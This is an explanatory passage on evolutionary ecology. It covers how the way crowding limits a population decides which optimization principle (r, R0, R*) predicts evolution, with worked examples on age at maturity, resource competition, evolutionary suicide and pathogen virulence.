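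The next table compares three ages at maturity when both death rates are 0.25 in an uncrowded habitat. The numbers for this model, here and below, are illustrative calculations from Metz and colleagues' formulas, not published results.

| Age at maturity, T | r | R0 | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.212 | 3.06 | **0.718** |
| 3.1 | **0.228** | 3.86 | 0.687 |
| 5.0 | 0.191 | **4.58** | 0.555 |

Each measure picks a different age. Suppose crowding raises only juvenile deaths, and a biologist predicts T = 5 because it has the highest R0. A population with T = 5 would grow until the juvenile death rate reached 0.555. In that environment, a mutant that matures at 2.4 leaves 1.48 offspring on average, so it can invade. Once the mutant has taken over, the juvenile death rate is 0.718, and an animal with T = 5 leaves only 0.44 offspring on average.

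We can also get all six results by comparing the gain from waiting to mature with the risk. Waiting raises a juvenile's future birth rate by a fraction 1/(T − 1) per unit of time, but the juvenile may die first, at the juvenile death rate. At the ESS, these two rates are equal. If crowding affects only adult deaths, births or a fixed delay, the juvenile death rate stays at 0.25, so 1/(T − 1) = 0.25 and T = 5. If crowding raises all deaths equally, the juvenile death rate reaches 0.48 and T falls to 3.1. If it raises only juvenile deaths, the rate reaches 0.72 and T falls to 2.4. If it slows development, T also falls to 2.4, because each extra unit of development then takes 2.9 units of time.

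The kind of crowding matters less when the population is less crowded. If the uncrowded adult death rate were close to 1.15, above which no type could persist, the population would be barely crowded and evolution would favour an uncrowded age at maturity of about 5 in all six cases.

### Different patterns in the field and the laboratory

A laboratory can hold the environment constant, but in the field crowding changes until R0 equals 1. The same type may therefore have different death rates in the two places, and may even mature at different ages. The next table compares two species that differ only in their uncrowded adult death rate, which is 0.25 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The juvenile death rate is 0.25 for both, and the laboratory is uncrowded.

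| Effect of crowding | Evolution maximizes | T in the laboratory | T in the field | Adult death rate in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all deaths equally | r | 3.1 and 3.6 | 3.1 and 3.6 | 0.48 and 0.64 |
| Raises adult deaths | R0 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 1.15 and 1.15 |
| Reduces births | R0 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Adds a fixed delay | R0 | 5 and 5 | 11.1 and 8.3 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
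| Slows development | ψ | 2.4 and 3.2 | 6.9 and 5.9 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Raises juvenile deaths | ψ | 2.4 and 3.2 | 2.4 and 3.2 | 0.25 and 0.5 |

If crowding slows development, the species with the higher adult death rate matures later in the laboratory but earlier in the field. This is because the other species becomes more crowded, which lengthens its juvenile period by a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the first. If crowding instead raises adult deaths, the two species have different adult death rates in the laboratory but the same rate in the field, because crowding makes up the whole difference.

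Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes, unrelated population dynamical details*, used the six cases to argue that an optimization principle does not determine the pattern biologists will observe. Evolution maximizes R0 both when crowding reduces births and when it adds a fixed delay, but in the field the age at maturity is unrelated to adult mortality in the first case and falls as adult mortality rises in the second. The optimization principle is ψ both when crowding slows development and when it raises juvenile mortality, but the trends in the field are opposite. Maturity comes later at higher adult mortality whether crowding raises all deaths or only juvenile deaths, although the principles differ. Metz and his colleagues conclude that an optimization principle is a technical help that "has in general no further biological relevance".

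### Mortality and the pace of life

We can use the same model to examine a much-debated prediction. In 1957, George Williams argued that populations with higher adult death rates should evolve to age faster, because a durable body is of little benefit to an organism that will probably die soon. Later biologists applied the idea to extrinsic mortality, meaning deaths from outside hazards that are equally likely at all ages, and to the pace of life more generally.

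Suppose a new hazard raises both uncrowded death rates in the model from 0.25 to 0.35. If evolution maximizes R0, the favoured uncrowded age at maturity falls from 5.0 to 3.9, in line with the idea of a faster life. If it maximizes ψ, the age rises from 2.4 to 2.7. If it maximizes r, the age stays at 3.1, because crowding then kills fewer animals, which leaves the total death rate unchanged.

Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017), in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, found this kind of compensation in a more detailed model, in which organisms divide resources among growth, repair and reproduction. Extrinsic mortality did not affect age at maturity when crowding acted on survival in general, but it did when crowding acted on fertility or juvenile mortality.

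de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, explain the disagreement with imaginary mice and bats that have five young each time they breed. A mouse has a 20% chance of surviving to each breeding season and a bat has a 60% chance. A mutation that lets an animal breed a second time adds 20% to a mouse's lifetime offspring and 60% to a bat's. If crowding reduces fecundity equally at all ages, these are the right figures to compare, and selection for a longer life is stronger in bats, as Williams would predict. Without crowding, growth rate is the right measure. The second breeding season then raises the number by which the population multiplies each season from 1 to 1.17 in mice and from 3 to 3.51 in bats, a gain of 17% for both. Bats are more likely to live to breed again, but their population grows so fast that late offspring count for less.

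They then simulated ten kinds of population regulation in animals that can age more slowly if they reproduce less. High extrinsic mortality favoured fast lives when crowding reduced reproduction or the chances of young joining the population, and slow lives when crowding reduced the survival of older individuals.

Real crowding may fall between the standard cases. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* describes a continuum between two extremes. Evolution maximizes R0 if crowding kills only juveniles, and r if it affects all ages equally. The age at maturity falls from the first extreme to the second. But when the length of the juvenile period can evolve, it also matters how crowding kills juveniles. R0 is the right measure if every type loses the same fraction of its young. If crowding instead raises the death rate throughout the juvenile period, the model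 of Metz and colleagues gives an age at maturity of 2.4, which is below both the 3.1 that maximizes r and the 5.0 that maximizes R0.

Baldini showed that this problem affects an influential theory of human evolution. In 2000, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used R0 to argue that higher extrinsic mortality favours earlier maturity and less investment in survival. They assumed that the population was not growing, but did not specify how crowding limited it. Baldini solved a version of their model numerically and found that higher extrinsic mortality favoured earlier maturity when crowding reduced fertility, but later maturity when crowding raised mortality equally at all ages. Compensation was not exact in this model because extrinsic mortality multiplies a death rate that individuals can reduce, so raising it also increases the benefit of investing in survival.

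### What a life cycle can guarantee

Most organisms have more complicated life cycles than these. Rueffler, Metz and Van Dooren (2012), in *What life cycle graphs can tell about the evolution of life histories*, looked for features of a life cycle that guarantee an optimization principle. Their graphs have a point for each state, such as seedling or adult, and arrows for the survival, growth and births that connect one year's states to the next. A loop is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting state without repeating any other state. Its strength is the product of the numbers on its arrows.

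Rueffler and colleagues combine the loops into a quantity Q that has the same sign as invasion fitness, at least for mutants similar to the resident. If every loop shares a state with every other, Q is the sum of their strengths minus 1. Loops that do not touch require further terms. An optimization principle exists if Q has the form

Q = g1(X) e1(E) + g2(X) e2(E),

where e1 is positive and g2 is never zero. Evolution then maximizes g1 divided by the absolute value of g2. In other words, one must be able to sort the terms of Q into two groups, and in each group separate the effect of the traits from the effect of crowding.

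The smallest example is a plant with one state and two loops. Each year a plant leaves f new plants and survives with probability s, so Q = f + s − 1. In a hypothetical comparison, a short-lived type has f = 0.8 and s = 0.5, and a long-lived type has f = 0.4 and s = 0.8.

| Crowding reduces | Evolution maximizes | Short-lived type | Long-lived type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | f/(1 − s), which is R0 | 1.6 | **2.0** |
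| Survival | s/(1 − f) | **2.5** | 1.33 |
| Both, by the same factor | f + s, which is e^r | **1.3** | 1.2 |

If crowding reduces births and survival by amounts that vary independently, we can no longer sort Q into two such groups, and neither type ranks above the other in every environment.

Rueffler and colleagues list 16 arrangements of traits and crowding that give an optimization principle, with a formula for each. They do not claim the list is complete. They assume that crowding is always harmful, that the population settles at a stable size, and that crowding changes a rare mutant's births or survival by a factor that does not depend on the mutant's traits.

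Their work also qualifies the severe conclusion of 2008. Even if an optimization principle reveals little about patterns across species, it simplifies evolution within a species. When such a principle exists, populations with nearby trait values gradually evolve toward any value that resists invasion by similar mutants.

Some recent theory looks for the ESS directly, without an optimization principle. In *Life history evolution and uninvadable mortality schedules with and without intergenerational energy*, Avila and Lehmann use the mutant's R0 to do this and compare human life histories with and without transfers of energy from older to younger people. Transfers lengthen the juvenile period and the lifespan, because children can grow for years while consuming more than they produce. *Evolution of Senescence by Damage Accumulation That Accelerates With Age* instead calculates selection on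 ageing in humans, killer whales, baboons and lions under different assumptions, including no crowding and crowding that affects reproduction.

### Evidence on where crowding acts

Studies of large mammals give some support to R0. According to Baldini, environmental stress affects the survival of young animals more than that of adults, and adult fertility also seems sensitive to it. Baldini knew of only one human study, which found that crowding raised mortality among the youngest and oldest people in a New Guinea population. If crowding acts mainly on births and infant survival, R0 may be a good approximation, but effects on the oldest age groups would not fit the standard case.

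de Vries and colleagues suggest reasoning in the opposite direction. Where field studies find fast lives under high mortality, as Williams predicted, this may be indirect evidence that crowding harms the young. The inference is weak by itself, since the six-case model shows that different kinds of crowding can produce the same trend.

The effect of crowding on population growth is hard to measure directly, even with long records. *Dynamics of a goshawk population across half a century* reports that the population grew slightly more slowly when it was larger. But simulated populations with no crowding effect showed a similar, weaker pattern, and the probability that the real pattern was stronger than the simulated one was 0.87. Identifying the life stage responsible for a crowding effect requires even more data.

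Experiments show that crowding changes what selection favours. *The ecogenetic link between demography and evolution* (Kokko and López-Sepulcre, 2007) describes one in which James Bull and colleagues grew viruses on a constant supply of bacteria. At first the viruses were scarce, so each usually had an infected cell to itself, and selection favoured fast multiplication. As their numbers rose, viruses more often shared cells, and types that could exclude or exploit rivals replaced the fast multipliers.

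Crowding can also alter the results of artificial selection. *Genetic, Environmental, and Stochastic Components of Lifespan Variability* reports that selecting fruit flies for long life worked well when many larvae shared the food, but had little or no effect when few did. *A development-centric perspective on pace-of-life syndromes* describes an experiment on bulb mites, whose males may develop thick legs for killing rivals. In populations with little food, males evolved over 15 generations not to develop these legs, whichever type of male the experimenters selected against.

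Experiments on harvested fish bear more directly on age at maturity. *Fast Phenotypic and Genetic Changes in Life History and Mortality* cites several in which removing large fish led to smaller adults within three to six generations, and some in which it led to earlier maturation. These experiments control which fish die but not how crowding limits the population. A direct test of Mylius and Diekmann's argument would keep replicate populations of one species under different kinds of crowding and compare the ages at maturity that evolve. Food shortage would affect newborns in some populations and all ages in others.

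## Competition for one resource: the R* rule and the worst tolerable environment

Competition for a resource gives the theorem's environmental number a concrete meaning. Suppose several types of consumer depend on the same resource, as algae in a lake may depend on dissolved silicate. Each type needs a minimum level of the resource to replace its losses, which the ecologist David Tilman called R*. (R* is an amount of resource, whereas R0 is a number of offspring.) While the resource is above a type's R*, that type's population grows and consumes more, until the resource falls to R*. Types with a higher R* then decline, while any type with a lower R* can still grow and reduce the resource further. The type with the lowest R* displaces all the others.

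The resource level is the theorem's φ, and more of it helps every type. Evolution therefore minimizes the resource level and maximizes ψ = −R*. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) describes Tilman's rule as a special case of pessimization. Metz and colleagues presented their principle as a generalization of the older idea that evolution minimizes the availability of a limiting resource.

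### R* in a chemostat

A chemostat is a well-stirred culture vessel. Fresh medium containing a nutrient flows in at a constant rate, and the same volume of the mixture flows out. The dilution rate D is the fraction of the volume replaced per unit of time, so it is also the rate at which organisms wash out. A common formula for growth per head at resource level R is mR/(K + R), where m is the maximum growth rate and K, the half-saturation constant, is the resource level at which growth is half its maximum. Invasion fitness is then

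ρ = mR/(K + R) − D.

To find R*, we set this to zero. That gives mR = D(K + R), and so

R* = KD/(m − D).

The type can persist only if m is greater than D and the incoming medium contains more of the resource than R*.

The next table compares a type that grows fast when food is plentiful with a type that does well when food is scarce. All the worked numbers for this model, including these, are illustrative.

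| | R* at D = 0.25 | R* at D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A (m = 1, K = 1) | 0.33 | **1.0** |
| Type B (m = 0.6, K = 0.3) | **0.21** | 1.5 |

At the lower dilution rate, B wins. It grows at a rate of 0.07 in the environment set by A, while A declines at about the same rate in the environment set by B. At the higher dilution rate, A wins. The winner changes at D = 0.43, where both types have an R* of 0.75.

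This reversal does not contradict the theorem, because the organisms do not influence the dilution rate. Each fixed D gives a ranking of types, and a different D may give a different ranking. The same thing happens when a range of types is feasible. Suppose types with a higher maximum growth rate m also have a higher half-saturation constant K, with K = m². R* is then lowest at m = 2D, so evolution would produce a maximum growth rate of 0.5 in a chemostat with D = 0.25 and 1 in a chemostat with D = 0.5.

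As with the hardy and fast types, growth in uncrowded conditions doesn't reliably predict which type wins. With unlimited food, A grows faster than B at any dilution rate. B grows faster only when the resource is below 0.75, and at D = 0.25 each type reduces it well below that level.

### Tests with algae and other organisms

The R* rule is unusually easy to test because one can measure how each species grows alone at different nutrient levels, calculate its R*, and then see which species survives when they grow together. Sommer (1994) credits Tilman's 1977 experiments with giving momentum to this research. Those experiments used two freshwater diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, which are single-celled algae that need silicate for their cell walls. Tilman (1981), in *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, then grew four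 species in all six possible pairs, and the results "often agreed" with the theory.

An experiment on temperature comes closest to the reversal in the table. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports competition between *Asterionella* and another diatom, *Synedra ulna*, from 8°C to 24°C. Measurements of how each species grew on silicate predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it, and they did. The resource was silicate throughout, but temperature determined which species needed less of it.

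Reviewers have disagreed about how well tests support the theory. In 2005, Thomas Miller and colleagues went through 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's main publications and found only 26 with well-designed tests of the theory's predictions. These papers contained 42 tests, of which about 75% supported the theory. For the R* rule itself, they counted eight papers in favour and five against. *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?* (2007) re-examined the same 13 papers and concluded that 12 supported the rule and that the conditions in the other did not allow a proper test. It also cited many more supporting experiments from the microbial and aquatic literature. Miller, Burns and colleagues replied in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*. They restated their main conclusions, including that there were few good tests and that most used algae and other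 freshwater producers in laboratories or small experimental systems.

The two sides differ mainly over how to classify a handful of papers. The evidence is good for small organisms in well-mixed containers, where the experimenter can ensure that only one nutrient is scarce. There is much less evidence from the field, where those conditions may not hold. Most of these experiments also test competition between established species, not between mutants of one species. The same rule determines which competitor displaces the other in both cases, but competition between species does not show which values of m and K mutation can produce.

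### When two resources are scarce

If two nutrients can run short, each type has an R* for each, and there may no longer be a single ranking of the types. In Tilman's first pair of diatoms, *Asterionella* copes better with low phosphate and *Cyclotella* with low silicate. The following numbers are invented to represent such a pair. A type grows only if each nutrient is above that type's minimum for it.

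| | Minimum phosphate | Minimum silicate |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphate specialist | 0.1 | 2 |
| Silicate specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the water supplies the two nutrients in a ratio at which each specialist, growing alone, first runs short of the nutrient the other specializes in. The phosphate specialist lowers silicate to 2 and leaves plenty of phosphate. The silicate specialist needs only 0.5 of silicate, so it can invade. When the silicate specialist grows alone, it lowers phosphate to 0.5 and leaves plenty of silicate. The phosphate specialist needs only 0.1 of phosphate, so it can invade too. As with the sex ratio, no function of the traits can place each type above the other. The effective dimension of the feedback is now two, which in general allows up to two types to coexist at steady numbers.

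The rule applies again when one nutrient is much scarcer than the other. If phosphate limits both types, the phosphate specialist wins, and if silicate limits both, the silicate specialist wins. The theory therefore predicts that the dominant species will change with the supply ratio of the two nutrients. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) list controlled competition experiments testing this prediction in bacteria, phytoplankton, zooplankton and land plants, as well as field studies that support it. They add that ecologists still debate how much depends on nutrient ratios and how much on absolute amounts.

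How many variables matter is partly an empirical question. In experiments with phytoplankton, Sommer varied the ratio of silicon to nitrogen and the light. Swimming algae called flagellates gave way to diatoms as the ratio rose. Light did not affect this change, but it did affect which species did best within each group. Brighter light and longer days caused similar shifts in dominance, so Sommer could treat them as one variable, the daily dose of light. Theory had suggested that their effects would differ.

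### When the resource fluctuates

Even with one resource, the R* rule can fail if the resource level fluctuates. Robert Armstrong and Richard McGehee showed in 1980 that two consumers can then coexist indefinitely on a single resource. This happens because growth levels off when food is plentiful, so a type's average growth depends on how the resource level varies as well as on its average.

For example, of the two types in the chemostat table, B wins at D = 0.25 when the resource level is steady. If the resource is instead at zero half the time and at 1.5 the other half, neither type grows in the bad periods. In the good periods B grows at 0.5, so its average growth is 0.25, which just covers its losses. A grows at 0.6 in the good periods, so its average is 0.30 and it can invade. A grows faster in these periods because B is already close to its maximum growth rate and A is not.

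In Armstrong and McGehee's models, consumers can cause the fluctuations themselves. If the resource is a living population, a consumer like B, whose growth levels off early, can drive it through repeated booms and crashes, while a consumer like A may leave it steady. B can then invade A, because A's steady resource level of 0.33 is above B's R*, and A can invade B if B's cycles are large enough.

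An optimization principle still holds in a fluctuating environment if every type responds to the same average of that environment. This is the case in the earlier crowding model with the hardy and fast types, where the yearly growth factor is a·f^b.

### Evolution away from chaos

That crowding model can produce chaotic population cycles. Gyllenberg and colleagues examine the version with f = 1/(1 + E), where E is the total crowding. Michael Hassell, John Lawton and Robert May made this version well known in 1976 by using it to test whether single populations are likely to be chaotic. Metz and colleagues interpret the trait a as reproduction in a boom and 1/b as the ability to cope with a bust. Evolution maximizes (ln a)/b.

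To see what this implies for the cycles, we can work out when a population of one type settles down. Near its steady size, a small deviation is multiplied each year by 1 − q, where

q = b(1 − e^(−ψ)) and ψ = (ln a)/b.

If q is below 2, deviations shrink and the population settles. If q is above 2, they grow and the population keeps fluctuating.

Gyllenberg and colleagues expect that a type that reproduces more in booms will usually suffer more in busts, so that a and b rise together. The next table uses a made-up trade-off of this kind, ln a = 4 − 4/b.

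| Sensitivity to crowding, b | Growth factor in an empty habitat, a | ψ = (ln a)/b | q | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.6 | 0.36 | 3.0 | Fluctuates |
| 6 | 28.0 | 0.56 | 2.6 | Fluctuates |
| 2 | 7.4 | **1.00** | 1.3 | Settles |

The type with b = 2 has the highest ψ on this trade-off. Evolution starting from b = 10 would lead to b = 2, and the fluctuations would stop along the way. Gyllenberg and colleagues likewise find that, under a reasonable trade-off, the ESS generally lies where the population is stable. Neither r nor R0 ranks the types in the same order in every environment, so evolution does not "just maximize" either.

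The calming effect depends on the trade-off as well as the optimization principle. If b could not change, evolution would still maximize (ln a)/b, but only by raising a. For b = 6, the population settles as long as a is below 11.4. Selection would raise a above that value and cause the fluctuations that it removes in the table.

### When the best type destroys its population

An optimization principle ranks types by the conditions they can tolerate, regardless of how large or safe their populations would be. In the chemostat, for example, R* does not depend on how much biomass a type makes from each unit of resource. Suppose the medium supplies 10 units, D is 0.25, and type B makes half as much biomass per unit as type A. A alone would maintain a biomass of 9.7 and B alone only 4.9. B still wins because its R* is lower, and total biomass falls by about half. Evolution does maximize population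 density in the special case where density is the only environmental variable that matters and every type suffers from it.

Selection can drive a population to extinction, which biologists call *evolutionary suicide*. Parvinen and Dieckmann showed with two models that this can happen even when evolution follows an optimization principle, where the winner is the type that can survive in the worst environment.

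The first model has consumers that harvest a living resource. The resource has an Allee effect, which means that its members do worse when they are few, perhaps because they fail to find mates. With N for the density of the resource and the parameter values that Parvinen and Dieckmann used, its growth rate per head without consumers is

18N/(1 + N) − 1 − 8N.

This growth rate is zero at N = 0.125 and at N = 1. A population that starts above 0.125 grows or shrinks to 1, and one that starts below 0.125 dies out. Consumers with harvesting intensity s grow at a rate of 0.9sN − 0.1 per head, so their R* is 0.1/(0.9s). A mutant that harvests more intensively has a lower R* and always spreads.

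At s = 0.15, consumers hold the resource at a steady 0.74. This level falls as s rises, reaching 0.5 at s ≈ 0.222 (calculated here from the equations). Above N = 0.5, the resource recovers from a dip because it grows faster per head. Once the level is below 0.5, the Allee effect slows that growth after a dip, so the dip deepens and the two populations begin to cycle. When harvesting rises by less than 1% more, to s ≈ 0.2238, the cycle disappears. Consumers then become so numerous in a boom that the resource cannot recover from the crash that follows, and both populations die out from any starting point.

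Parvinen and Dieckmann write that the most efficient consumer "may indeed be too efficient". R* is the average resource level at which a type would break even, but a population of that type may not be able to keep the resource near that level.

They contrast this with a version in which consumers also harm one another directly, at a rate proportional to their density. This version collapses at s ≈ 4.28, without cycles. The densities decline smoothly as s evolves, and then the steady state merges with an unstable one and both vanish. Parvinen and Dieckmann classify this version as non-optimizing because resource density and consumer density enter the growth rate as two separate environmental variables. But it has an optimization principle by the theorem's sign condition. A higher s raises a consumer's growth rate whatever the two densities are, so a mutant can invade exactly when it harvests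 more intensively than the resident. This difference in definitions strengthens their main conclusion, because even the simpler route to extinction is compatible with an optimization principle.

In the second model, a population of size x becomes s·x²·e^(−x) in the next generation. The factor x² reflects the difficulty of finding a mate when numbers are low, and e^(−x) reflects crowding. A mutant with value s′ has s′/s times the resident's growth factor in every generation, so selection always raises s. As s rises, the population goes from a steady size to regular cycles and then to chaos. Parvinen and Dieckmann found that the population dies out when s exceeds about 19.63.

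We can calculate this limit from the crash that follows the largest possible generation. A population of 2 produces that generation, and the population survives the crash only if enough individuals remain to find mates.

| s | Largest possible population | Population one generation later | Minimum needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.1 | 0.29 | 0.072 |
| 19.63 | 10.6 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 0.047 | 0.053 |

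At s = 20, the chaotic fluctuations eventually bring the population close enough to 2 to set off a boom that drives it extinct. Selection doesn't prevent this, because a mutant with a slightly higher s does better than the resident in every generation.

In the models, population numbers usually fall gradually before a steady state disappears by merging with an unstable one, and conservation managers might notice this decline. Extinction through cycles or chaos may come without such a decline, and the only warning may be a change in the size or timing of the fluctuations.

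It is hard to say how often this happens in nature. Parvinen and Dieckmann note that the fossil record contains vast numbers of extinctions but rarely shows whether selection caused them. They also list several things that could prevent selection from causing extinction, such as disadvantages of the evolving trait, the joint evolution of another trait, and division into local populations where neighbours are related.

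A trade-off can be enough by itself to keep the resource stable. Suppose, for illustration, that more intensive harvesting also shortens a consumer's life in the first model, so that its death rate is 0.1 + s² instead of 0.1. R* is then (0.1 + s²)/(0.9s), which is lowest at s = 0.32. Evolution still minimizes the resource level, but the minimum is now 0.70, where the resource is stable.

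## Virulence: when pathogens maximize R0

Pathogens compete for hosts they can infect. For much of the twentieth century, biologists expected pathogens to evolve towards harmlessness, since a pathogen that kills its hosts destroys its own supply of them. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (Visher, Evensen and colleagues, 2021) reviews the argument that replaced this view in the 1980s. A pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host is more likely to infect the next host on contact, but it also does more damage, and it cannot spread from a host it has killed. Selection may therefore favour an intermediate level of harm.

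In the models, *virulence* (α) is the rate at which an infection kills its host, and β is the transmission rate. The textbook claim is that evolution produces the pathogen with the highest R0. Epidemiologists always calculate R0 for one environment, a population in which nobody else is infected.

### The standard model

The standard model divides hosts into susceptible, infected and recovered. Infected hosts die of the disease at rate α, die of other causes at rate μ, and recover at rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) on average. While it lasts, it causes new infections at rate βS, where S is the density of susceptible hosts. If that density is S0 before the disease arrives,

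R0 = βS0/(μ + α + γ).

Virulence on its own lowers R0, because it shortens the infection. Higher virulence can raise R0 only if more virulent strains also transmit faster or are harder for the host to clear. If the transmission rate β is proportional to virulence α, R0 keeps rising with α and the model predicts maximum virulence. If β levels off as α rises, R0 peaks at an intermediate virulence.

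The following numbers are illustrative, as are those in later disease-model examples unless a source is named. This example uses μ + γ = 1, S0 = 2 and the trade-off β = 4√α.

| Virulence α | Transmission β | R0 | Susceptible density once established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 4 | **4.0** | **0.5** |
| 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.625 |

To check whether evolution really leads to the peak, suppose strain X is established and its numbers are steady. Each infection then causes exactly one new infection, so the density of susceptible hosts has fallen to S = (μ + α + γ)/β, with X's values on the right. If recovery from either strain gives full immunity to both, a mutant Y meets the same susceptible hosts. The number of new infections it causes per infection is its *reproduction ratio* in the environment set by X, written R(Y, E(X)). Substituting for S gives

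R(Y, E(X)) = R0(Y)/R0(X).

The mutant can invade exactly when its R0 is higher than the resident's. In the table, a mutant with α = 1 has a reproduction ratio of 4.0/3.2 = 1.25 among residents with α = 4. Each successful invasion lowers the density of susceptible hosts, so maximizing R0 amounts to minimizing that density, just as the R* rule minimizes a resource.

### The exact condition

Lion and Metz (2018), in *Beyond R0 maximisation*, argue that biologists have taken this result for a general law, when it depends on how simple the model is. They give the exact condition. Evolution maximizes R0 if and only if

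R(Y, E(X)) = [R0(Y) φ(E(X))]^q,

where φ depends only on the environment and the exponent q is positive but may depend on both strains. A resident's reproduction ratio is 1 in its own environment, so φ(E(X)) must equal 1/R0(X). The expression in brackets is then R0(Y)/R0(X), and raising it to a positive power cannot move it from one side of 1 to the other. In the standard model, q = 1 and φ is the fraction of the original susceptible density that remains.

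A model that fails this test can still have an optimization principle, but for a quantity other than R0. When R0 determines which strain wins, strains with different R0 values cannot coexist for long, so Lion and Metz regard the lasting coexistence of different pathogen strategies in nature as a direct challenge to the textbook claim.

### Four ways to limit the hosts

The standard result can fail even if the disease stays the same. Dieckmann and Metz (2006), in *Surprising Evolutionary Predictions from Enhanced Ecological Realism*, compare four models of the same disease, in which infected hosts neither recover nor reproduce. The models differ only in how crowding limits the host population. Without crowding, hosts reproduce at rate b and die at rate d, and infection adds α to the death rate. The density of infected hosts is I, and the strength of crowding is κ.

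| Effect of crowding | Reproduction ratio | Evolution maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the birth rate by κ(S + I) | βS/(α + d) | R0 |
| Raises the death rate by κS | βS/(α + d + κS) | (β − κ)/(α + d) |
| Raises the death rate by κS² | βS/(α + d + κS²) | Nothing |
| Raises the death rate by κ(S + I) | βS/(α + d + κ(S + I)) | Nothing |

Dieckmann and Metz suggest thinking of crowding as fights between hosts. When only S appears in the death rate, infected animals suffer from fights but do not start them.

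If crowding lowers births, an infected host's lifespan does not depend on how many others there are. This model behaves like the standard one.

If crowding raises the death rate by κS, a higher density S of susceptible hosts gives the pathogen more hosts to infect but also shortens infections. The first effect is always larger, so S is still a single number that affects every strain in the same direction, and an optimization principle exists. A strain breaks even at S = (α + d)/(β − κ), and evolution favours the strain with the lowest break-even density, which need not be the strain with the highest R0. Suppose b = 5, d = 1 and κ = 1, so that an uninfected population has S0 = 4.

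| | R0 | Susceptible density once established | Reproduction ratio in A's environment | Reproduction ratio in B's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain A (β = 3, α = 1) | 2.0 | **1.0** | 1 | 1.125 |
| Strain B (β = 6, α = 5) | **2.4** | 1.2 | 0.86 | 1 |

Strain B has the higher R0, yet A can invade B and B cannot invade A. R0 is calculated for an uninfected population, where hosts are so crowded that an infected animal would soon die anyway, so A's lower virulence gives it little advantage. Once either strain is established, there are far fewer susceptible hosts. Infected animals then live longer if the disease doesn't kill them, which helps A. B has the higher reproduction ratio only when S is above 2, and S is below 2 once either strain is established.

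The R0 ranking also depends on the hosts' birth rate. If b were 2.5 instead of 5, S0 would be 1.5, and R0 would be 1.29 for A and 1.20 for B. A would still win, because b does not appear in (β − κ)/(α + d).

The death rate can instead rise by κS², for example if hosts become more aggressive as their numbers grow. The environment still acts only through S, but a higher S no longer always helps a strain. Each strain can spread only at intermediate densities, because there are too few hosts to infect below that range and infected hosts die too quickly above it. With b = 10, d = 1 and κ = 1, strain A from the table grows only when S is between 1 and 2, while a very virulent strain with β = 6.5 and α = 9 grows only when S is between 2.5 and 4. Once established, A keeps S at 1 and the virulent strain keeps it at 2.5, so neither can invade the other and no function of the traits can rank them. Strain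 A can persist once it is common, although its R0 among uninfected hosts is 0.82, too low to start an epidemic.

If the death rate rises with the total density of hosts, S + I, a mutant's success depends on both S and S + I. With b = 5, d = 1 and κ = 1 again, strain A holds the total density at 2.0, where a more virulent strain with β = 6 and α = 4.8 has a reproduction ratio of 1.026. The more virulent strain holds the total density at only 1.63, where A has a reproduction ratio of 1.023, so each strain can invade the other. Infected hosts die sooner in the denser population, which favors faster transmission, while the sparser population favors longer infections.

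In the last three models, the strain with the highest R0 changes with S0, which could alert a modeller to the problem. Dieckmann and Metz therefore add a fifth model without this warning sign. Crowding lowers the birth rate, and the disease also kills faster when more hosts are infected, which they attribute, tongue in cheek, to an overstretched health service. This changes α to α(1 + θI). When nobody else is infected, I is zero, so R0 has its ordinary formula and its peak does not depend on S0. But S and I now affect mutants separately, so the model has no optimization principle. If β is proportional to √α and infection is common enough to double the disease's death rate, the ESS has half the virulence that maximizes R0.

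### What real diseases add

Lion and Metz list six ordinary features of disease that usually add environmental variables. Two of them change how long an infection lasts, and the earlier trade-off β = 4√α shows whether they raise or lower the best virulence. Under that trade-off, the best virulence equals the total rate at which infections end for reasons other than the disease killing the host. That rate is 1 in the standard example, so R0 peaks at α = 1.

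When mortality is density-dependent, as in the last row of the table of models, this death rate depends on the total number of hosts. If the disease reduces host numbers and the rate falls from 1 to 0.7, the ESS virulence is 0.7. An R0 calculation uses the death rate in the crowded, uninfected population, so it predicts too much virulence. Lion and Metz cite work that identified density-dependent mortality as a key factor in the evolution of Marek's disease on poultry farms.

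Multiple infection, by contrast, selects for higher virulence. If one strain can take over a host that another has already infected, the density of infected hosts affects a mutant's fitness in two ways, because these hosts are extra targets for the mutant and also a source of rivals that may displace it. If takeovers end infections at a rate of 0.5, the ESS virulence in the example rises from 1 to 1.5, even if all strains are equally good at taking over. If more virulent strains are better at taking over, selection favours still higher virulence. Some experiments with malaria support the prediction that competition within hosts selects for virulence.

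With partial cross-immunity, hosts that recover from one strain are only partly protected against others. A mutant can therefore infect some hosts that have recovered from the resident strain, and it can infect more of them the more it differs from the resident. This advantage is negligible for mutants similar to the resident, so evolution at first approaches the virulence that maximizes R0. The pathogen population may then split into a virulent strain and a milder one. A biologist who stopped observing before the split would wrongly conclude that evolution had maximized R0.

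When a pathogen has several routes of transmission, its spread usually depends on several densities. A pathogen that also passes from parent to offspring depends on the hosts' birth rate as well as on the supply of susceptible hosts. Once the disease has thinned the population, each surviving host has more young and there are fewer susceptible hosts outside its own offspring to infect. The pathogen then benefits more from keeping its host alive than it did in the uninfected population, so the ESS is less virulent than maximizing R0 would predict. Sexual and non-sexual transmission, or direct contact and contaminated surroundings, can also depend on different densities.

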